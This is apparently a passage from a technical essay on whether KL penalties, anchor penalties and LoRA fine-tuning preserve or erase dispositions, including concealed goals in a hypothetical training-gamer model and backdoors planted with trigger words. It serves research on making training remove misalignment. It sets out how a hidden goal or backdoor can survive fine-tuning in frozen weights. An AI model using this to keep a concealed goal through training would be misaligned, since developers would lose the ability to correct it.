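The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much extra reward justifies a given move away from the reference. The best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B a probability of 0.1. If B earns one more point of reward than A and $\beta = 1$, B's probability is multiplied by $e$, which gives 0.272. Dividing 0.9 and 0.272 by their sum gives about 0.77 for A and 0.23 for B. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and A's probability falls to 0.04%. If the two answers earn the same reward, the factors cancel and the probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1 for any $\beta$.

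Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Two outputs with equal reward therefore keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference model. Without the KL penalty, any distribution over the highest-scoring outputs is optimal, including one that puts all its probability on a single output.

A KL penalty therefore preserves the relative probabilities that the reference model gives to equally rewarded outputs, whether the resulting behavior is good or bad. A pretrained model's tendency to admit uncertainty, or to flatter, stays if the reward doesn't depend on it.

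A KL penalty can protect a goal that appears in written reasoning. In the earlier example, 90% of a model's equally rewarded reasoning texts mentioned paperclips and 10% mentioned staples, and if decay lowered the paperclip share to 80%, nothing restored it. A KL penalty with the original model as the reference effectively adds $\beta\ln(\pi_0/\pi)$ to each text's reward. At 80%, that is $0.12\beta$ for paperclip texts and $-0.69\beta$ for staple texts, so training pushes the paperclip share back toward 90%. But the reference model must already have the goal. If the goal formed after developers saved the reference, the same penalty discourages text that reveals it.

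### A test with preferences that earn no reward

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*. They pretrained small transformers to predict sequences of symbols from a random process whose hidden state had two parts. They then trained the models further with a reward that depended only on whether the model chose a symbol from the right class. The first part of the hidden state determined the right class. The pretrained model's preferences among the symbols within each class depended on the second part and did not affect the reward.

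With a KL coefficient of at least 0.04, the trained models closely reproduced these preferences. The slope of the new log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities) against the old was between 0.93 and 1.02, where 1 is an exact match. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning in the main setting made the models choose the same symbol in each class regardless of the sequence. A simple probe could still recover much of the information about the second part from these models' internal activity, although their decisions no longer depended on it.

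Removing the penalty had the opposite effect in two language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, making their within-class preferences ten to twenty times stronger. With the penalty, the preferences first overshot those of the base model and then returned to them, taking up to 10,000 steps at a coefficient of 0.04. The task used artificial strings of letters, so these results don't establish how large the effect would be in ordinary training.

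Li, Zheng and colleagues also trained small models for 50,000 steps with a weight decay coefficient of 1, ten times the usual value for language models. They tracked information that affected neither the reward nor the next symbol. After supervised fine-tuning under this decay, their probes recovered at most 1.2% of what they had recovered before. After reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, 64% of the information remained in the transformers, even though the optimal policy doesn't need it. This may be because the information shares weights with the preferences that the penalty maintains.

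### Behaviour that the penalty doesn't cover

In practice, the training program computes the penalty only on the model's own responses to training prompts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual estimate, which at each token is $\beta$ times the difference between the token's log probabilities under the trained model and the reference model.

By the chain rule, every term in the penalty's gradient with respect to a weight contains the derivative of an output with respect to that weight. For an unused weight, these derivatives are zero, so the penalty neither shrinks the weight nor protects it from decay. In the earlier network with three hidden neurons, where decay changed an answer only for an input outside the training data, a KL penalty computed on the two training inputs would have been zero throughout.

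The penalty also gives little protection to behaviour that is rare in training. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that this direction of the KL divergence penalizes a model for producing outputs that are unlikely under the reference model, but not for dropping outputs that the reference would produce. If the reference shows some behaviour with probability $p$, and the model drops it while keeping everything else in proportion, the divergence is only $-\ln(1-p)$.

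| Probability of the behaviour in the reference | Divergence if the model drops it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.105 |
| 1% | 0.010 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 |

With $\beta = 0.04$, the KL penalty for dropping a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 responses is 0.000004 points of reward. Even a tiny reward advantage for the alternatives would outweigh it.

### Three anchors compared

The place toward which a penalty pulls the model is sometimes called its anchor. Ordinary weight decay has its anchor at zero, and a KL penalty has its anchor at the reference model's outputs. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, recommend a third anchor for fine-tuning, the starting weights $w_0$. Their penalty, L2-SP, is

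$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert w - w_0\rVert^2$$

They also work out where the weights settle if the loss is approximately quadratic. Let $h$ be the curvature of the loss in some direction, and let $w^*$ be the value that would minimize the loss alone. With L2-SP, the weights in that direction settle at

$$w = \frac{h}{h+\alpha}\,w^* + \frac{\alpha}{h+\alpha}\,w_0$$

The loss has zero curvature along a direction that doesn't affect it, so the formula gives $w = w_0$ there. An ordinary L2 penalty replaces $w_0$ with zero, so the weights' component along that direction goes to zero.

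To see the difference, suppose the network that outputs $w_1 + w_2$ starts with weights (2, 0), a dormant circuit depends on $w_1 - w_2$, and a new task requires an output of 3. The table shows where plain gradient descent ends up if all the penalties are weak.

| Penalty | Final weights | Strength of the dormant circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | (1.5, 1.5) | 0 |
| L2-SP | (2.5, 0.5) | 2 |
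| KL penalty alone | (2.5, 0.5) | 2 |
| KL penalty and weight decay | (1.5, 1.5) | 0 |

Only L2-SP holds the dormant circuit in place. With the KL penalty alone, the circuit survives because nothing changes its weights, and adding weight decay erases it. L2-SP would also block one goal from being replaced by another that uses smaller weights, because any such change moves the weights away from their starting values.

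The pull of L2-SP can be very slow. If the optimizer applies it in a separate step, as AdamW applies decay, the distance from the starting weights has the same half-life as an unused weight under ordinary decay, which is millions of steps at the usual settings for reinforcement learning. An unused weight that other updates have moved would hardly return. Developers who want a noticeable pull use much larger coefficients. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026), for example, tried 30 and 300 on a video-search model. At 300, the score on general searches was 56.6, compared with 54.7 without an anchor and 58.1 with an anchor on the model's outputs. An output anchor can therefore preserve visible behaviour better than L2-SP, even though it doesn't hold unused weights in place.

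Li, Grandvalet and Davoine measured how much image classifiers forgot when they learned a new task. A network that had learned to recognize places lost 24.1 percentage points of accuracy on its original task after fine-tuning with an ordinary L2 penalty, but only 5.3 points with L2-SP. Most of the weights involved were probably in use during fine-tuning, so L2-SP may have helped partly by limiting how much the new task overwrote them, as well as by not decaying weights toward zero.

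A stricter approach is to reset weights to their starting values after every step. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) used this approach after an attempt to freeze part of a model failed. The developers had set the gradients of the existing vocabulary rows to zero while training new rows, but AdamW's decay still changed the existing rows by about 4% over 8,000 iterations. The score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 79.0% to 34.0%. A later run on Indian-language text alone reached 50.0%, and the score returned to 79.0% only when the developers also included some text in the language they wanted to retain. Decay was therefore probably not the only cause of the fall.

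### Anchors that depend on use

Some methods pull certain weights toward their pretrained values more strongly than other weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) multiplies each weight's L2-SP penalty by an estimate of how sensitive the model's outputs are to that weight on a chosen set of data. If a weight has no effect on the outputs for those data, its multiplier is zero, so EWC doesn't protect it from ordinary decay. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Tian, Huang and Kira, 2024) introduced Selective Projection Decay (SPD), which pulls a layer toward its pretrained values only at steps where that layer's update seems to be heading toward a higher loss.

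In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with a KL penalty. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a million Spanish-English sentence pairs, then tested its general abilities and whether it still followed instructions about how to translate, such as a request for a formal tone.

| Method | General abilities | Translation instructions |
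|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| No anchor | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| KL penalty | 57.8 | 32.1 |
| EWC | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| SPD | 60.2 | 53.3 |

The KL penalty helped little. Scholz and colleagues attribute this to the penalty covering only the translation examples, so that it didn't constrain the model's responses to other prompts. A stronger penalty would probably have preserved more, but it would also have slowed learning of the new task. SPD preserved the translation instructions best among the methods that didn't train on examples of them, but the score still fell by 17.8 points.

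### KL divergence and forgetting

A KL penalty could still protect unexpressed abilities indirectly, by limiting how much training disturbs the rest of the network. The best evidence for this comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using supervised fine-tuning in some runs and reinforcement learning in others. At the same performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning did much better on unrelated tests. However, the reinforcement learning runs had no explicit KL penalty.

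The KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model had forgotten. A quadratic curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. The researchers also tested a small image network that had learned to classify digits and clothing, and then trained only on whether digits were odd or even. For this network, a quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. When the researchers chose the network's training labels to keep the KL divergence as low as possible, it forgot less than with reinforcement learning.

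These results suggest that training that changes outputs less on the new task also does less damage elsewhere. But Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge they don't know the mechanism, and their results mainly concern damage from gradient updates. Decay of an unused circuit is by definition an exception, because it removes an ability while the KL divergence on the training task stays at zero.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward finds the policy closest in KL divergence to the starting model among those that are always correct, even without a KL penalty. If the starting model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 and a wrong answer 0.2, that policy gives the correct answers 0.75 and 0.25, keeping their ratio at three to one. The theorem requires that any mixture of two available policies is also available, which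 may not be true of a neural network. Li, Zheng and colleagues found that their models trained without a penalty moved away from this policy, so developers can't rely on reinforcement learning alone to preserve such ratios.

### Subliminal learning

Training a model to match another's outputs can transfer traits that those outputs don't visibly express. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they prompted a teacher model to show some trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on the numbers sometimes acquired the obsession. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, but that weaker transfer also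 occurs between different models.

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues suggests why the shared starting point matters. The reasoning is easiest to follow in a linear approximation. Let $\Delta$ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let $J$ contain the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights on the training inputs. The outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap of this step with $\Delta$ is

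$$\Delta\cdot\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are about. It can transfer a trait that never appears in training, but only if the trait depends on some of the same weights as the training outputs. If a direction $d$ doesn't affect the training outputs, then $Jd = 0$ and the step doesn't move the student's weights along $d$.

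A KL penalty could restore an unexpressed trait in the same way, with the reference model acting as the teacher, though this is an inference that none of these experiments tests directly. Suppose the reference has weights (2, 0), its output is $w_1 + w_2$, and decay has reduced the trained model's weights to (1.8, 0). Matching the reference's output adds 0.1 to each weight, giving (1.9, 0.1). A dormant trait that depends on $w_1$ alone recovers half of what it lost, while one that depends on $w_1 - w_2$ recovers nothing because that difference is still 1.8.

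By the same reasoning, a KL penalty toward a model without a trait should make the trait harder to acquire. The evidence is mixed. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), a strong KL penalty reduced the rate of misaligned responses in students from 29.6% to 3.6%, but it also lowered accuracy on the training task by 12.3 percentage points. Some of the reduction may have occurred because the students learned less from the teacher overall.

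Feng and colleagues found that a stronger penalty toward the reference model can strengthen the transfer of a hidden trait during preference tuning. They trained models on pairs of answers selected to carry a hidden liking for owls. The models barely acquired the liking at a penalty coefficient of 0.02, and raising the coefficient from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the transfer. In other experiments, penalties that pulled weights toward their starting values also strengthened transfer. Feng and colleagues suggest that regularization favours simple changes to the model, and that a general liking for an animal is a simpler change than memorizing many individual examples. A penalty toward a trustworthy reference therefore does not guarantee that a model will not acquire a hidden trait from its training data.

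### Which recipes use a KL penalty

Whether developers use a KL penalty depends partly on where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate model trained on human judgements scores the answers, and the penalty helps prevent the main model from exploiting the scoring model's errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most implementations of this method still used a KL penalty as of 2026.

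Many developers drop the penalty when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics. Li, Zheng and colleagues write that most current recipes set $\beta$ to zero. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) discusses two influential examples from 2025, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO. DAPO's developers argued that training need not suppress a large divergence from the initial model if it supports better reasoning. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four other works from 2025 that report better performance without the penalty.

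Without a KL penalty, the objective makes no reference to the base model, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. A pretrained disposition that earns no reward may then survive, grow stronger or disappear from the model's behaviour, depending on the details of training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that PPO still limits how far the model moves at each step, and that stopping training at a chosen KL divergence often has much the same effect as an explicit penalty. But a limit on each step doesn't pull the model back toward where it started.

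Other developers keep the penalty. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 744-billion-parameter model on example answers, with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a frozen copy of the base model as the reference. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) argues that removing the penalty from reinforcement learning is often unwise because the penalty helps prevent incoherent outputs, but acknowledges that a fixed reference limits how far the model can improve.

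*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) shows that the penalty can reduce performance much more on some tasks than on others. With a coefficient of 0.3, a small model kept its original variety of solutions on one task and still solved about as many problems as it did with a rival method, which rehearses solutions found earlier in training. On a mathematical task, the same coefficient cut the share of problems solved within eight attempts to 21%, compared with 82% for the rival method.

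A third option is to update the reference during training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes ProRL, which periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model during long training runs. Its developers found that the penalty from a fixed reference eventually dominated the objective and stalled learning. *ARMOR* uses the best model so far as the reference in one phase of training.

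In theory, updating the reference preserves the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded outputs but steadily weakens the protection of less rewarded ones. If training reaches the optimum before each update, the policy after $n$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_0 e^{nr/\beta}$, as if $\beta$ had been $n$ times smaller. In the example with answers A and B, A's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.77 after one round, 0.55 after two and 0.31 after three.

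Real training doesn't reach the optimum exactly, and each update of the reference model makes any accidental drift part of the new reference. If a disposition has weakened by the time of the update, the penalty then maintains only the weaker version. If the model has become a training-gamer since the last update, the new reference has the same concealed goal, and the penalty starts preserving any signs of that goal in the model's outputs. Neither the old nor the new reference directly protects weights that never affect those outputs, although such weights would hardly decay during reinforcement learning anyway.

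## Frozen base weights in low-rank fine-tuning

A KL penalty lets unused weights decay, and L2-SP pulls them back only slowly. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps a model's original weights fixed, so they don't decay at all. It trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and adds their effect to that of the originals. If a concealed goal is in the original weights, premise 4 of the shrinkage argument is false while developers train only the adapter.

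### How LoRA works

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, replace a weight matrix with

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $W_0$ is the pretrained $m \times n$ matrix, $B$ is $m \times r$, and $A$ is $r \times n$. The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the adapter can act along, and the constant $\alpha$ scales its effect. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one.

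A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, or about 0.8% as many. A rank-1 adapter has 8,192.

### What weight decay does to an adapter

The optimizer updates only $A$ and $B$, so $W_0$ receives neither gradient steps nor decay and stays constant during fine-tuning. Setting the gradients of $W_0$ to zero would not freeze it, because AdamW would still decay it, as happened with the Indian-language model.

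Decay pulls $A$ and $B$ toward zero, which pulls $W$ back toward $W_0$. Suppose all the matrices are single numbers, with $W_0 = 2$, $B = 1$, $A = 0.5$ and $\alpha/r = 1$, so $W = 2.5$. If decay halves both factors, their product falls from 0.5 to 0.125, and $W$ becomes 2.125. If full fine-tuning had produced the same weight of 2.5, decay that halved it would give 1.25.

The adapter's contribution fell to a quarter when its factors fell to a half. Cesista, Simal and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Muon*, show that a step of decay on both factors has this effect on their product:

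$$B_{t+1}A_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\,B_tA_t$$

An unused component of an adapter therefore has a half-life of $\ln 2/(2\eta\lambda)$, half that of its factors. To make LoRA match full fine-tuning, Cesista and colleagues multiply each factor by $\sqrt{1-\eta\lambda}$ instead of $1-\eta\lambda$, and *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) uses the same correction.

LoRA also works best at a higher learning rate, about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). With the same decay coefficient, an unused adapter component would then fade about twenty times as fast as an unused weight in full fine-tuning. Even so, at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a coefficient of 0.1, 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning would remove only about 0.6% of the component.

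Decay also affects which changes an adapter makes. According to *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (2025), decay on the two factors under plain gradient descent acts like a penalty on the nuclear norm of their product (the sum of its singular values). This penalty can remove weak components entirely, as in the earlier calculation for two weights in series. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) reports that stronger decay concentrated a LoRA adapter's effect in fewer directions in a 500-step fine-tuning run on GPT-2.

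### A concealed goal in the base model

Suppose a model already has a concealed goal when developers start training it with LoRA. The adapter can counteract or redirect the goal, but it can't gradually remove it from the frozen base weights. If the developers remove the adapter, they get the original model back, including the goal. Hu and colleagues note that developers can do this even after adding the adapter to the base weights, by subtracting $BA$. The subtraction may leave small rounding errors, so only a separately stored base model is certain to be exact.

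The replacement argument also fails in low-rank fine-tuning. The original goal adds nothing to the penalty because its weights are frozen, but any substitute requires a nonzero adapter, which is penalised. Decay therefore favours the goal the model already has.

Decay could revive a goal that fine-tuning had suppressed. Suppose the base model's goal has a strength of 1 and the adapter cancels it by adding −1. If later training no longer requires the cancellation and decay reduces both of the adapter's factors to 90% of their original size, the adapter contributes −0.81 and the goal returns at a strength of 0.19. If full fine-tuning had instead reduced the goal's weight to zero, decay would leave it at zero.

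In the earlier network that outputs $w_1 + w_2$, full fine-tuning from (2, 0) to an output of 3 with weak decay erased a dormant circuit that depends on $w_1 - w_2$. Suppose developers instead use a rank-1 adapter whose $A$ happens to start at (1, 0). Plain gradient descent first takes the combined weights to about (2.85, 0.15), because the adapter initially grows in the direction of $A$'s random starting values. This raises the dormant circuit's strength from 2 to 2.71, although the task does not require it. Weak decay then gradually removes this accidental change, bringing the weights toward (2.5, 0.5) and the dormant circuit's strength back to 2.

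### How a goal can change while its weights stay frozen

A goal may need only a pointer to a concept, and a very small adapter can move a pointer. Let the vectors $p$ and $s$ represent paperclips and staples, and let $v$ be the internal activity that motivates the model. If the frozen matrix contains the pointer $vp^{\top}$, the adapter can add $v(s-p)^{\top}$:

$$vp^{\top} + v(s-p)^{\top} = vs^{\top}$$

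The model's goal is now staples. The added matrix has rank 1, so 8,192 adapter weights would be enough for a matrix of the size above. A similarly small change could stop the model from using the goal. Weight decay works against both changes, so they would have to come from the gradient.

In practice, adapters alter dispositions the base model learned earlier. *CSULoRA* (2026) warns that small low-rank updates can substantially change the refusal behaviour a model learned in safety training. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) attached different adapters to a frozen Llama-3.1-8B and measured the direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing requests. An adapter trained on a harmless task moved this direction moderately, and five adapters with planted backdoors moved it much further.

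Adapters can also weaken abilities a model learned before fine-tuning, even though its base weights are frozen. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that ordinary LoRA substantially reduced performance on these abilities. Penalizing changes that matter for them preserved about 4 percentage points more of that performance.

### How much each method forgets

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on programming and mathematics. Some runs continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens, and others used much smaller sets of questions and answers. The researchers measured forgetting by averaging scores on three tests of common sense and science. The table compares full fine-tuning with rank-256 LoRA, showing the best score on the new skill at any point in training and the score on the older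 abilities at or near the end.

| Training data | Method | New skill | Older abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Full | 26.3% | 54.5% |
| Code | LoRA | 22.4% | 61.7% |
| Mathematical web pages | Full | 29.3% | 61.3% |
| Mathematical web pages | LoRA | 20.3% | 61.6% |
| Mathematical questions and answers | Full | 64.2% | 55.9% |
| Mathematical questions and answers | LoRA | 63.4% | 56.7% |

LoRA caused much less forgetting than full fine-tuning when the new material was code, but hardly less when it was mathematics. On programming questions and answers, rank-256 LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less. Adding weight decay to full fine-tuning did not reduce forgetting, but the coefficients were only 0.00005 and 0.0001. If the software multiplied them by the learning rate, as most libraries do, the decay would have been negligible, so the comparison may be weak evidence about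 stronger decay.

The lower forgetting could simply mean that LoRA learned less. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues tested this in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), using RoBERTa, a small language model, on six classification tasks. LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning when the two reached equal accuracy on the new task. But at high learning rates it forgot more, so freezing the weights doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities.

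Shuttleworth and colleagues traced much of LoRA's forgetting to "intruder dimensions", strong directions in the fine-tuned matrix that resemble none in the original. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to existing directions. The team reduced the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix of a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics to 30% of its strength. Accuracy on the new task fell by 0.1%, while forgetting fell by a third. This worked without retraining because the frozen weights still held the older abilities, which the adapter had been interfering with.

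### Whether planted triggers survive

Luong and Chen compared how well the two methods remove backdoors from pretrained weights in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026). They planted a backdoor triggered by the rare word "mn" in three language models, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. The table gives the percentage of inputs containing the trigger that still produced the attacker's chosen answer.

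| Model | Task | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Film reviews | 77.6% | 99.7% |
| BERT | Customer reviews | 43.2% | 92.6% |
| BERT | Grammar | 99.6% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | Film reviews | 13.8% | 99.7% |
| RoBERTa | Customer reviews | 46.1% | 99.9% |
| RoBERTa | Grammar | 99.9% | 100% |
| LLaMA | Film reviews | 33.7% | 100% |
| LLaMA | Customer reviews | 99.6% | 100% |
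| LLaMA | Grammar | 100% | 100% |

Full fine-tuning often weakened the trigger, while LoRA almost never did. But the trigger survived full fine-tuning on the grammar task in all three models, so training every weight doesn't guarantee that the trigger is removed. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay, and gradient updates that overwrite the trigger's weights are a more likely cause of the difference than weight decay.

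Luong and Chen argue that LoRA fails mainly because its updates are too weak and point in unhelpful directions, and that low rank is not the main obstacle. For a simplified linear classifier, they prove that an adapter overrides the trigger if its scaling factor exceeds

$$s^* = \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{eff}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\Delta}}$$

The two $\sigma$ values are the largest singular values of the pretrained matrix and the adapter. $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ measures how strongly the pretrained weights favour the attacker's answer when the trigger is present, and $\rho_{\text{eff}}$ measures how reliably the adapter favours the correct one. If $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is 0.5, $\rho_{\text{eff}}$ is 0.25, and the pretrained matrix's largest singular value is ten times the adapter's, the scaling factor must exceed 20.

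Their modified method trains the adapter to rely less on the pretrained weights, then strengthens the adapter. On film reviews, this cut the trigger's success rate in LLaMA from 100% to 2.3%. The planted response was still in the frozen weights, so removing the adapter would bring it back. A concealed goal could survive in the same way, although a goal that shapes ordinary behaviour might be harder to override than a response to one word.

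### Reinforcement learning with frozen or nearly frozen weights

Developers can freeze the base weights during reinforcement learning without making training less effective. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama and Qwen models on math problems, rewarding correct answers, and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1.

The lab's explanation is that this kind of reinforcement learning provides very little information. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt provides one bit indicating right or wrong, the run provides about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters, which is more than enough to store them. A model could therefore learn to get high reward while all the weights behind an earlier goal stay unchanged.

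Full fine-tuning at the usual learning rates protects unused weights from decay almost as well as LoRA does. In the earlier example of 3,000 steps at a rate of $10^{-6}$, decay would change an unused weight of 0.02 by only 0.000006. Gradient steps in a consistent direction could move the same weight by about 0.003, or 500 times as far. For a goal that formed before reinforcement learning, the main difference between the methods is therefore that full fine-tuning can overwrite the weights that encode it, whereas LoRA can only add a low-rank update on top of them.

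### Where developers use low-rank training

Companies and researchers commonly use LoRA to customize existing models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) calls it the standard method and notes that public sites host hundreds of thousands of adapters. Kellogg's *ThinkyMachines* (2025) describes Tinker, the fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines Lab, as a LoRA training interface. Open-source tools also support LoRA. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to reproduce Thinking Machines Lab's results with the TRL library, and kalomaze's *RL Learning with LoRA* describes the addition of LoRA to prime-rl for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

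Pretraining recipes like those for DeepSeek-V3 and Olmo 3 train all the weights. Biderman and colleagues write that continued pretraining on billions of tokens usually does too, and they recommend LoRA for instruction fine-tuning rather than for it. Thinking Machines Lab finds that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning when the dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity. Developers therefore tend to reserve LoRA for stages where even full fine-tuning would cause little decay.

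Low-rank training is especially common in research on misaligned models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* uses rank-32 adapters for all its models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) trained rank-1 and rank-32 adapters on a frozen 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to make it behave badly and then well, and also in the reverse order. In such experiments, the planted behaviour starts out in the adapter, so the effect of weight decay on it depends on how training continues.

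### Merging an adapter into the base model

Developers often merge a finished adapter by computing $W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ and storing the result as a single matrix. Hu and colleagues recommend this because the merged model runs as fast as the original. Merging leaves the model's behaviour unchanged apart from rounding, but it changes which weights weight decay can shrink in later training.

Suppose researchers have used an adapter to plant a concealed goal, and later training doesn't use the weights that carry it. The table shows how much of the adapter's contribution would remain after enough steps to halve a single unused weight. The learning rate and decay coefficient are the same in each case.

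| How training continues | Adapter's contribution left |
|---|---|
| Train the same adapter further | 25% |
| Merge it, then train a new adapter | 100% |
| Merge it, then train all the weights | 50% |

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studies realignment by merging a misaligned adapter into the base model and then training a new adapter on good behaviour. The merge makes the planted goal part of the frozen base, so decay on the new adapter cannot erode the misaligned change and would, if anything, pull the model back toward it. Testing the shrinkage argument on such a model would require merging the adapter and then training all the weights.

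Repeated merging can also damage what a model learned earlier. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging the adapter after each task and starting a new one. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning, and each merged adapter left its own intruder dimensions in the weights. A goal in the original weights would still be part of the sum, but later changes could increasingly interfere with it. If developers then resumed full training, weight decay would shrink the unused parts of the original weights and of all the merged adapters at the same rate.
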